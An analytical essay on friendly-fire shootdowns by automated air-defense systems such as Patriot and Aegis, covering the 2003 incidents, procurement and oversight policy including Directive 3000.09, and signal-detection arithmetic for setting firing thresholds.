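The ghost is in the same direction as the aircraft, so it also looks higher. If a jet is 15 km from the radar and 8 km up, its ghost appears 30 km away and 16 km up, and any movement across the radar's line of sight looks twice as fast. Postol found that at certain altitudes and spacings between radars, a ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a ballistic missile. The jet and its ghost lie on the same line from the radar, which might also explain how an interceptor aimed at a target that didn't exist came close enough to find the F/A-18.

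The operators treated the second battery's report as confirmation of the first. If Postol's theory is right and the radars were interfering with each other, a single fault could have produced both reports, so their agreement would be much less reassuring. IFF would also have been less useful, because a friendly reply comes from the jet's real position and might not clear a track 15 km behind it.

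Postol estimated the batteries' positions from an Army briefing slide and presented his explanation as a guess in the paper's title. But Hawley said investigators traced the false track in the F/A-18 case to radar interference, which supports Postol's general explanation of that case, though not every detail.

The evidence for a ghost target is weaker in the Tornado case. Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane* reports that Postol studied data appended to the official report and concluded that the "missile" was also a ghost, probably from other Patriots nearby. But the RAF board found that the Tornado's real descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a ghost isn't needed to explain the mistake. If Postol were right, a working transponder and tighter criteria, two of the obvious remedies, might not have saved the jet.

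### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Army had good reasons to value automation. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. They were easier targets because they were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But their short range made them harder to intercept, as did the coalition's wish to hit them high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

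Friendly flights vastly outnumbered these missiles. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, while some 60 Patriot fire units, up to 40 of them American and 22 from four allies, monitored the skies. The board estimated that Patriots had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, enough for even a very rare failure to kill someone. It called the operating protocol "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

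Hawley's 2007 report gives Patriot's fratricide rate as 18%, a figure that alarmed the Army. Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F/A-18, so two of their 11 engagements were false. The 18% is the share of engagements that were wrong, not the share of tracked friendly aircraft that were shot down. Measured against sorties, the loss was two in 41,000, or about one in 20,000. Both numbers are correct, but neither is a fixed property of the weapon. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the fratricide rate would have been about 2%. With only 11 engagements, one mistake more or fewer would also have changed the rate by about nine percentage points.

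The board found two problems outside Patriot's software. The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft also shared much less information than planners tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". The battery that shot down the Tornado was an extreme case because its communications equipment was still in transit.

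In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, when the coalition controlled the skies and anything flying was almost certainly its own. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, and the people firing thought they were shooting at missiles. A rule against engaging aircraft would have protected neither jet, because it would have depended on the same classification that had failed. Coyle's other suggestion, much more restrictive rules of engagement, is stronger. A rule that required outside confirmation before firing at an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado, though it would have put the battery at some risk if the missile had been real.

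Semi-automatic mode probably would not have saved the Tornado, since the crew chose to fire. Whether it would have saved the F/A-18 depends on whose account is right. If Hawley's is, a separate command to fire would have given the director a few more seconds and made clear what he was ordering. In CENTCOM's version, everyone was already convinced and would likely have approved the shot.

### What the Army changed

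After the F/A-18 went down, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred their crews from firing at anything, even in self-defense, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, the batteries faced no more missiles. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot engagements in 2017.

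The Army board recommended the reprimand because it believed the director had enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to believe the system was reliable. The same board harshly criticized that training, writing that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard".

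Operational tests before the war had also found that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in 1991. The Army did not fully correct the fault in later software or teach crews about it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

The Defense Science Board recommended that humans have more control over engagements and that crews train on confusing scenarios they had not been told about beforehand. The Army responded with a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, meant to fix many of the faults. It also tested a battalion-level fire coordination center, similar to the operations room on an Aegis ship. If the center worked, the decision to fire would move there from the two soldiers in the van, who had only partial information.

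Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a test of the new software in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed the scheduled training without reaching the required level of skill. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that using the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

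By 2017, the Army had added checks on engagement decisions and was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, using scenarios based on the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley said perhaps the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. But training hadn't become much longer, and soldiers still left these jobs before becoming really proficient. Tests of new software also still produced similar errors, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley's work concerns training and human error, so he may give those causes extra weight. But errors that recur in tests after a software fix are good evidence that faulty software was only part of the problem.

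The RAF board's reviewing commander wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff. He also called for a cockpit warning for any failure of the Tornado's IFF. Both measures address the fault that left the Tornado's crew unaware that their aircraft could not be identified.

### The F-15s lost over Kuwait in 2026

The 2003 shootdowns were discussed again after three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the jets were lost during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Jennings's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that neither side identified the Kuwaiti unit that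 fired.

The phrase "air defenses" suggests missiles on the ground, but it can also cover fighter jets. Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said a Patriot was generally accepted to be responsible and recalled the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns. Meanwhile, the Wall Street Journal had reported an American source's account that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the jets, as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). Another source told the Journal that this happened shortly after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, one of which killed six US service members, and that the Kuwaitis were on edge.

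The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reported that CENTCOM would not comment on that account while its investigation continued. Janes called the account uncorroborated. Some other evidence supports it. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, Newdick (2026) examined an unverified video that appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Newdick thought the video looked genuine and that the weapon was probably a short-range, heat-seeking Sidewinder. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that later reporting no longer treats ground-based missiles as the main explanation.

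A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a Sidewinder launches when the pilot presses the trigger. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three. If a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired, a person triggered each shot, and the losses have little to do with Patriot's automatic mode. They would be more like the Vincennes case, in which people expecting an attack misread what they saw.

The official record has added little since. In October 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire without naming a weapon. In December, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. The weapon and its firing mode remain officially unknown, so the losses can't count as evidence for or against automatic fire. Neither can the loss of an American F-16 near the Strait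 of Hormuz on December 4. According to CENTCOM's preliminary findings, another American aircraft had mistakenly targeted it.

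## Who sets the triggers, and who can change them?

The people at the console control only the last few settings of a weapon's trigger. Before a Patriot crew sees a track, a contractor's engineers have written the logic that classifies it, and analysts have supplied the numbers the logic compares it with. A headquarters has set the rules for when the crew may fire, and a government has approved the weapon. The times in the table are approximate and vary by weapon.

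| Who sets it | What they fix | How long before a shot | Who can change it in the field | Who answers for a bad setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's engineers | How the computer classifies tracks, which modes exist, what the screens show | Years or decades | Nobody; a change needs new software | Almost nobody; inquiries seldom look at contractors |
| Threat analysts | The speeds, heights and flight paths that mark a track as a threat | Weeks to years | On Aegis, the crew, by rewriting doctrine statements; on Patriot in 2003, apparently nobody in the battery | Unclear |
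| The commander on the spot | Which rules are live, which mode is on, whether launchers can fire | Seconds to hours | The commander | The commander, and often the crew |
| Headquarters | Rules of engagement | Minutes to months | Headquarters; crews can only ask | Senior officers, in principle |
| The government | Which weapons the military may build and field, and with what safeguards | Years | Nobody | Officials, to legislators and voters |

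### An automatic mode from a nuclear defense

Part of Patriot's engagement logic seems to come from an earlier system. Hawley, who worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s, once asked one of the contractor's engineers where the algorithms for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they were adapted from the logic in Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army ran briefly in the 1970s.

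Once a person authorized Safeguard to fire, its computer ran the battle largely on its own. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and a country under nuclear attack will tolerate a lot of error. Patriot works much lower down, in airspace it shares with airliners and returning jets, where radar tracks are easier to confuse. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

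Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews not to use the mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergency. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, for which semi-automatic mode was too slow, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was pleased with the result and kept using the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the risks, but it had no effect. The Army then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers, although a brittle system needs more training and experience.

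The Safeguard story rests on one conversation that Hawley recalled in print decades later. His argument about the poor fit doesn't depend on that story, but it applies less to ballistic missiles. Against them, Patriot's job is fairly close to Safeguard's, because the targets fall in a predictable arc and there is very little time. Patriot did well at that job in 2003. Problems arise when friendly aircraft share the sky, because their safety then depends on the computer telling a jet from a missile before the automatic part begins.

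Hawley also complains that the mode is nearly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. An Aegis captain can activate one rule in one sector and leave the rest unchanged. Patriot's commanders had no setting that fine in 2003, so they resorted to putting launchers on standby.

### The case that procurement sets the risk

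*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) develops a general theory from cases like this. Ding, a political scientist, argues that the way the US military buys software determines much of the accident risk years before anyone fires a weapon. Contractors typically follow a "waterfall" process, settling the written requirements first, then designing, building, testing and delivering the software. Operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

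When feedback comes late, crews are left with awkward screens, and faults that only real use would reveal stay hidden. Even a known fault can stay in place. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in a Patriot's software had grown over many hours of continuous use. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go that long without a reboot.

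Ding's strongest source on the Vincennes is Matt Jaffe, a Vietnam veteran who worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the main contractor for Aegis. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The Navy deployed Aegis without the indicator, and more than a decade after that argument, the Vincennes crew mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. Jaffe says the Navy discussed each requirements document in only one meeting, which lasted a few hours.

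The testing had problems too. Congress's audit agency listed many limitations at RCA's test site, which was on land and could not fire actual missiles. The agency had finished its interviews by March 1988, four months before the shootdown, so hindsight can't have affected the answers. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Navy's 153-page report on the shootdown and none to RCA.

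The Patriot evidence relies heavily on Hawley, so Ding and Hawley aren't independent sources. Raytheon won the contract to modernize Patriot's software in 1985 and didn't seek user feedback until the work was nearly done. Hawley remembers an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already paid for it. Pilots disliked flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army set out to study how alert the operators were, and ended up warning against blaming them too much for problems that began in the design.

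Two older theories explain the same accidents differently. According to normal-accident theory, the cause is the system's structure. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and in a "tightly coupled" one, trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A system with both properties will eventually have accidents, however good its staff. Supporters of high-reliability theory are more hopeful. They point to organizations such as the US Navy's submarine force, which run dangerous machinery very safely because they defer to experienced operators and learn from failures.

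Who should answer for a bad setting depends on the theory. High-reliability theory points to commanders and training, and Ding points to contractors and procurement officials. Normal-accident theory doesn't point to anyone in particular, except perhaps whoever decided to buy such a system.

Ding concedes that normal-accident theory best explains the F/A-18 case, since few people would have expected two radars to produce a false missile track together. The Tornado case better supports Ding's own theory, because testers had already found the classification fault and even a more experienced crew would have had little time or information to overrule the computer. The Gettysburg shootdown fits both Ding's theory and high-reliability theory, because a crew that had barely trained with the rest of its group was using equipment with known faults.

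But if most military software comes out of the waterfall process, most accidents will involve waterfall software whether or not the process causes them. A fair test would compare similar weapons built in different ways. Ding's only contrasting example is a program that scheduled flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force team wrote it and made a series of fixes within 12 hours with help from users. Scheduling flights is very different from deciding whether to shoot, and Ding accepts that a single mission isn't proof.

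The standby workaround doesn't fit neatly either. Commanders invented it in the field within days, so procurement didn't determine that particular risk, though they needed the workaround only because the designers had given them no finer control. The captain of the destroyer John S. McCain also relied on a workaround. He routinely ran the steering system in backup mode, partly because he didn't understand some of its automated functions. Backup mode removed safeguards, and in 2017 the ship turned and collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. High-reliability theorists usually consider it a strength when experienced people work around the rules. After the collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and kept the contractor on to redesign the controls.

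### Analysts, commanders and headquarters

The threat library, the stored description of the missiles and aircraft that an enemy might use, is between the software and the crew. Little public information exists about who compiles and approves these libraries for Aegis or Patriot, or how often they are revised.

The Tornado shows how much this work matters, since it met criteria based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on Iraq's. Ding suggests that earlier contact with operators could have led designers to build software that adapts to the threats in a given region. Aegis crews can already do something similar by revising their doctrine statements, but this also makes it easy for them to load a badly written rule.

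The commander on the scene has the fewest settings to choose from but tends to get the blame. Turning a key or changing a mode takes effect at once, so it is the easiest decision for an inquiry to find. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director over the F/A-18 shootdown, although the director had not written the automatic mode's logic and probably had not chosen the policy of relying on it.

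Headquarters can also act quickly. After the F/A-18 went down, it stopped Patriot crews from firing in self-defense just by changing the rules of engagement. But these rules depend on how the software classifies targets. The self-defense rule applied to the Tornado only because software written years earlier had labeled the jet a missile.

*Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009), a master's thesis by a US Navy officer, proposed putting the rules of engagement into the software too. The computer would check and enforce the rules, and people could only override it. Sanders's reason is lack of time, which is a fair reason for ballistic missiles. The design would apply orders faster and more consistently than a stressed crew could. But somebody would have to translate each new order into code and test it before it took effect, so the translator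 would also help set the trigger.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US government's main document on this question is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, goes through the 2023 version line by line in *NOTEWORTHY*. Both versions require "appropriate levels of human judgment" but don't clearly define "appropriate". An officer who picks the sector, rule and hours for an automatic mode has exercised some judgment, but the phrase doesn't settle whether that is enough.

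Hawley had seen similar language before. For about 20 years, air defense systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined either. In his experience, officials said they had met the requirement even when human control amounted to little more than "a warm body" at the console.

The limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre reads the new wording as ruling out weapons with no bounds in time or geography. But the wording gives no figures, so a ship could keep an automatic rule active in one sector for a month and still comply if its captain intended that.

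Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against urgent or massed attacks are exempt from senior review. The 2012 version of the exemption required people to be in the same place as the weapon, so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so a battery can now defend a base from elsewhere over a network. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships, whether or not the attack is urgent or massed. Scharre notes that the military could therefore put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Its operators could still stop it from a distance, but only while the link worked.

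Exempt systems still have to meet the requirements on testing, clear displays and human judgment. Under the directive, officials must also watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that require new tests. It isn't clear that a crew loading new firing criteria would count as such a change, even though lowering the minimum target speed to catch slow drones could expose many more aircraft to automatic fire.

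Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the risks and said it "revises, but does not radically change" the old policy. For air defense, the changes Scharre points out seem to loosen the policy slightly.

### The 2026 rewrite and Congress

President Trump signed the order to update the directive on June 5, 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the order also calls for a yearly review. The 90-day deadline for the update passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the update would preserve protections against the risks of autonomous weapons.

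NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official who responded to such worries by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The first claim is true only loosely, because the directive doesn't require a human in the loop. The second matches how inquiries have usually assigned blame, and it leaves out the people who wrote the software.

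*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the fullest summary of Congress's proposals, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add some detail. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

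The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses, which could matter a good deal for air defense. Hawley knew of Patriot's close calls in 1991 only from anecdotes, and a proper record might have alerted someone with the money to fix the classification fault. The draft has the Pentagon's operational testing office check performance, though that year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

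The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this version would extend the directive to mission planning. Neither version had passed the full Congress by the summer, and Liang thought the Senate language's passage was uncertain.

### Five seconds by law

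In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a firmer minimum, asking Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It argues that supervisors with less time just approve whatever the machine proposes. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defenses would be exempt. The group also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before awarding contracts, because the conditions for overseeing a system are mostly fixed by the time it is in service. Ding's cases support the certification proposal.

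With that exemption, the rule would hardly affect Aegis, Patriot or Phalanx when they are defending against missiles. The arithmetic in the first section suggests that some of these systems could wait. Against a missile flying at 700 meters per second, a five-second delay would move the first interception from 8.9 km away to about 7.1 km. Against one flying at 926 meters per second, there would still be time for one interception, at about 2 km, but not for a second try. Phalanx couldn't wait, because its range is too short.

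Five seconds is probably too short for an operator to exercise much judgment. It is a third of the time that Prengaman and colleagues allow for a manual decision, and the captain of Vincennes made his mistake even though he had minutes to decide. A waiting period also doesn't settle what the weapon should do if the operator doesn't respond. If it fires when the five seconds run out, it is still in automatic mode, with a delay.

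In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) makes the military case against rigid rules. Deveraux argues that people always control an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it, so policy should spell out the judgment required before activation. Trained and certified staff would plan each use and work through a checklist of restrictions for that mission, and the commander would answer for the result. Deveraux prefers this to sweeping limits, which might rule out sensible uses along with reckless ones.

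He also warns against keeping the authority to release these weapons at unnecessarily high levels of command. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot crews after the loss of the F/A-18 supports his warning.

Deveraux is right that people make decisions at every stage, but they also did in the Tornado case, where everyone involved had some control and nobody with good information was checking that particular aircraft. Planners can use their judgment to make such cases rarer, but they can't know in advance which jet will return with a failed transponder. Deveraux's proposal for a mishap database, modeled on the ones for aviation safety, is close to the Senate committee's and would be useful under either approach.

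### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could bind governments that disagree about these issues, but negotiations on one haven't started. On November 21, 2026, a week-long review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons.

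The parties instead gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for a binding text, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year.

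Even a binding treaty might change little about air defense. Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Aegis and Patriot target aircraft and missiles, so such a ban might not cover them. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over any use of force. Those rules could affect air defense more, depending on whether enabling an automatic mode hours before a shot counts as control.

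## How sensitive should a trigger be?

Whoever writes firing criteria has to decide how closely a track must resemble an attack before the weapon fires. With looser criteria, the weapon fires on more of the incoming missiles but also on more friendly aircraft.

The trade-off exists because some returning jets look like missiles on radar, even though most missiles fly differently from most returning jets. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) models many yes-or-no questions, including whether an approaching plane means to attack a ship, as two overlapping curves along a scale of evidence, with a threshold somewhere on the scale. In its mammogram illustration, a strict threshold finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women. A looser one finds 95 cancers but flags 50 healthy women. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of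 error, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

### A rule for when to fire

The best threshold depends on how many objects of each kind are in the sky and how bad each error would be. Swets and colleagues credit the formula for this threshold to the engineers Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it for electronic signals in 1954. Nowak's lecture notes, *Introduction to Detection Theory* (2011), give a short derivation that is easy to apply to air defense.

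Suppose H hostile and F friendly objects will come within range of a weapon. A fraction h of the hostile objects and a fraction f of the friendly ones produce a particular radar picture, such as "fast, descending, no IFF reply". The weapon can either fire at everything that looks like this or hold fire.

- Firing hits F × f friendly objects, at a total cost of F × f × (cost of a false engagement).
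- Holding fire lets H × h hostile objects through, at a total cost of H × h × (cost of a miss).

Firing is the better choice when holding fire would cost more. Rearranged, that means the weapon should fire when

h ÷ f > (F ÷ H) × (cost of a false engagement ÷ cost of a miss)

The left side, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favors "hostile" over "friendly". The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, so it leaves out the price of the interceptor.

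### The rule applied to Iraq in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq involved 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi missiles, so F ÷ H is about 4,600. If a false engagement and a miss are equally bad, the evidence must favor "hostile" by about 4,600 to 1, or by about 460 to 1 if a miss is ten times worse.

Those figures are lenient, though they sound strict. At 4,600 to 1, an object that barely meets the threshold is as likely to be friendly as hostile. At 460 to 1, it is ten times as likely to be friendly as hostile, and the rule still requires firing. Criteria that matched 95% of missiles and barely passed the 460-to-1 test would also match about 85 friendly flights over the campaign.

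Patriot's actual record was much better. It engaged every missile and only about one friendly flight in 20,000, which easily passes the equal-cost test, yet commanders found the losses intolerable. Perhaps they considered a false engagement far worse than a missed missile. Or perhaps they weren't weighing the two errors against each other, and thought that no weapon should shoot down its own side's jets that often.

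Swets and colleagues describe another approach that fits this attitude better, which is to set the highest tolerable false-alarm rate and then catch as many real cases as possible within it. Suppose that commanders want fewer than 0.1 expected false engagements over the whole campaign. Then

0.1 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 2.4 errors per million sorties

Patriot's rate in 2003 was about 49 per million, roughly twenty times higher. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one false engagement during the war would be nearly one in ten. The advantage of a fixed limit on false engagements is that nobody has to weigh a pilot's life against the lives of soldiers in a barracks. But the limit doesn't control how many missiles get through, so someone has to check that separately.

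These calculations are greatly simplified. Many batteries may observe the same sortie, which is how the Defense Science Board arrived at millions of possible observations. With five million independent chances for error, the same limit would allow only two errors per 100 million. But the chances aren't independent, since a jet with a dead transponder fails every query. The right error rate is somewhere between this figure and the earlier one, but nobody can say exactly where.

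The sorties also weren't equally risky. A jet descending toward a battery is much easier to mistake for a missile than a tanker circling far behind the front. False tracks don't appear in the sortie count, because no aircraft produced them. And planners didn't know in advance that Iraq would fire nine relevant missiles.

### Different skies need different settings

A commander has to set a trigger using a forecast, and the right setting can depend heavily on that forecast. In a war with 900 incoming missiles and only 4,100 friendly flights, if shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through were equally bad, the evidence would need to favor "hostile" by only about 4.6 to 1, a thousandth of the figure for Iraq. A battery set for that war would be dangerously sensitive over Iraq, even with the same hardware and software. The mismatch can also develop during a campaign, as the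 enemy runs out of missiles and friendly aircraft come to make up most of the traffic.

In peacetime, both parts of the formula favor stricter settings. Hostile objects are very rare, and a false engagement could destroy an airliner or start a war. Suppose a ship expects one attack in ten years and sees 100,000 harmless aircraft in that time. Even if a false engagement were only as bad as a missed attack, the ship would need evidence 100,000 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft.

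The danger of missing an attack remains, however. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, points to the frigate USS Stark, which was nearly lost to an Exocet missile in the Persian Gulf in 1987, when the United States was not at war. Whitely also notes that many naval missions are for peacekeeping and have very restrictive rules of engagement, and that an attacker can hide among local air traffic.

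Whitely's fictional example suggests a compromise. When an aircraft leaves a busy commercial route, the system changes its identity from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile", and then to "positive hostile" only when missiles separate from it. Officers first engage in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic for the last missiles. Firing therefore requires a lot of evidence at first, and less once an attack has plainly begun. This works if the attacker gives some warning, but it wouldn't help much if the first sign of an attack were a missile crossing the horizon.

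Commanders can also change how many friendly objects a trigger might catch. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, routes that friendly aircraft can take home without danger from their own side's weapons. If pilots keep to these corridors, the trigger can be more sensitive elsewhere, though an enemy missile might also fly down one.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust thresholds badly. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had engineering students set the threshold of an alert for faulty products (*User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*). The students knew how common faults were and what each error would cost, but none of the groups chose the best settings. Earlier research found that people tend to choose less extreme thresholds than they should. In one earlier experiment, about 30% of adjustments went in the wrong direction.

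If a weapon needs evidence of thousands to one before it acts, people who adjust its setting too little would leave it too sensitive. The experiment suggested that people choose settings closest to the best ones when they know how likely an alert is to be right. Its participants were students inspecting imaginary products, so it is weak evidence about naval officers. Still, an air defense console could provide similar information by showing how many friendly aircraft a proposed rule would match for each expected missile.

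### What more evidence costs

Engineers can ask for more evidence before a system fires, but extra evidence takes time or lets some real threats through.

The simplest method is to require several radar detections. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes how the Navy's shared-tracking network and the Ship Self-Defense System do this. Many surveillance systems report a track only after four detections in seven opportunities, each roughly where the object should be. Random clutter, such as echoes from waves, rarely produces such a sequence.

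The table shows the trade-off for a radar that rotates once every four seconds. It assumes that clutter puts an echo in the right place on 1% of sweeps, and that sweeps are independent. The four-second and 1% figures are invented, but they show how quickly the odds improve and how much time that takes.

| Detections required | Odds that clutter alone passes | Time after the first detection | Distance covered by a 700 m/s missile |
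|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | None | None |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 4–8 s | 2.8–5.6 km |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 8–16 s | 5.6–11.2 km |
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 12–24 s | 8.4–16.8 km |

The last rule is too slow to protect a ship from the fastest missile in the first section, which hits 20 seconds after it comes into view. The delay tends to be longest near coasts, where there is more clutter, so a tracker needs more detections to keep false tracks down.

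The Navy's engineers saved time by using Doppler measurements, which give an object's approach speed from the frequency of its echo. Clutter seldom gives two echoes with matching speeds. According to Thomas and colleagues, requiring two detections in three opportunities with a Doppler match can handle denser clutter than requiring four in seven without one, at the same rate of false tracks. For a very fast approaching object close to impact, the system can announce a track after a single detection, but the track still needs a high enough quality score before a weapon fires.

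Repeated detections are evidence that an object exists, but they don't show that it is hostile. A friendly jet will satisfy a trigger that requires any number of detections, and so could a radar ghost that recurs on every sweep.

A second sensor can help more if it fails for different reasons. Prengaman and colleagues estimate that one radar near a coast succeeds about 95% of the time, while ship defense needs about 99.8%. If either of two independent sensors can start an engagement, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of threats. That nearly meets the target, but a false alarm from either sensor can also start an engagement.

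Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real threats. If the sensors are independent and each gives a false alarm in one case in a thousand, both do so in only one case in a million. But if each detects 95% of real threats, both detect only about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), so the share missed nearly doubles, from 5% to almost 10%. Waiting for the slower sensor also adds seconds to the response.

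The one-in-a-million figure is also too low if the sensors share a weakness. If just 1% of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that also sets off the other, joint false alarms occur about once in 100,000 cases, ten times as often as planned. Prengaman and colleagues therefore recommend mixing sensor types, such as radars on different frequencies, infrared sensors, and receivers that pick up a missile's own radio emissions. The two Patriot batteries that agreed before the F/A-18 shootdown used the same type of radar.

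Engineers can also narrow the criteria to threats that the enemy is known to have, as the RAF board wanted after the Tornado was lost. This adds no delay, but the system may ignore a weapon that intelligence analysts missed. If the analysts' list covers 95% of the missiles that an enemy actually fires, automatic fire can't stop more than 95%, however good the radar is.

### "Many, many years"

Swets and colleagues found that buyers of aircraft cockpit warning systems commonly required a high detection rate but set no limit on false alarms, and manufacturers were willing to comply. They also cite a proposed detector for explosives in luggage that would catch 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. Because bombs are rare, it would have produced an estimated five million false alarms for each real one.

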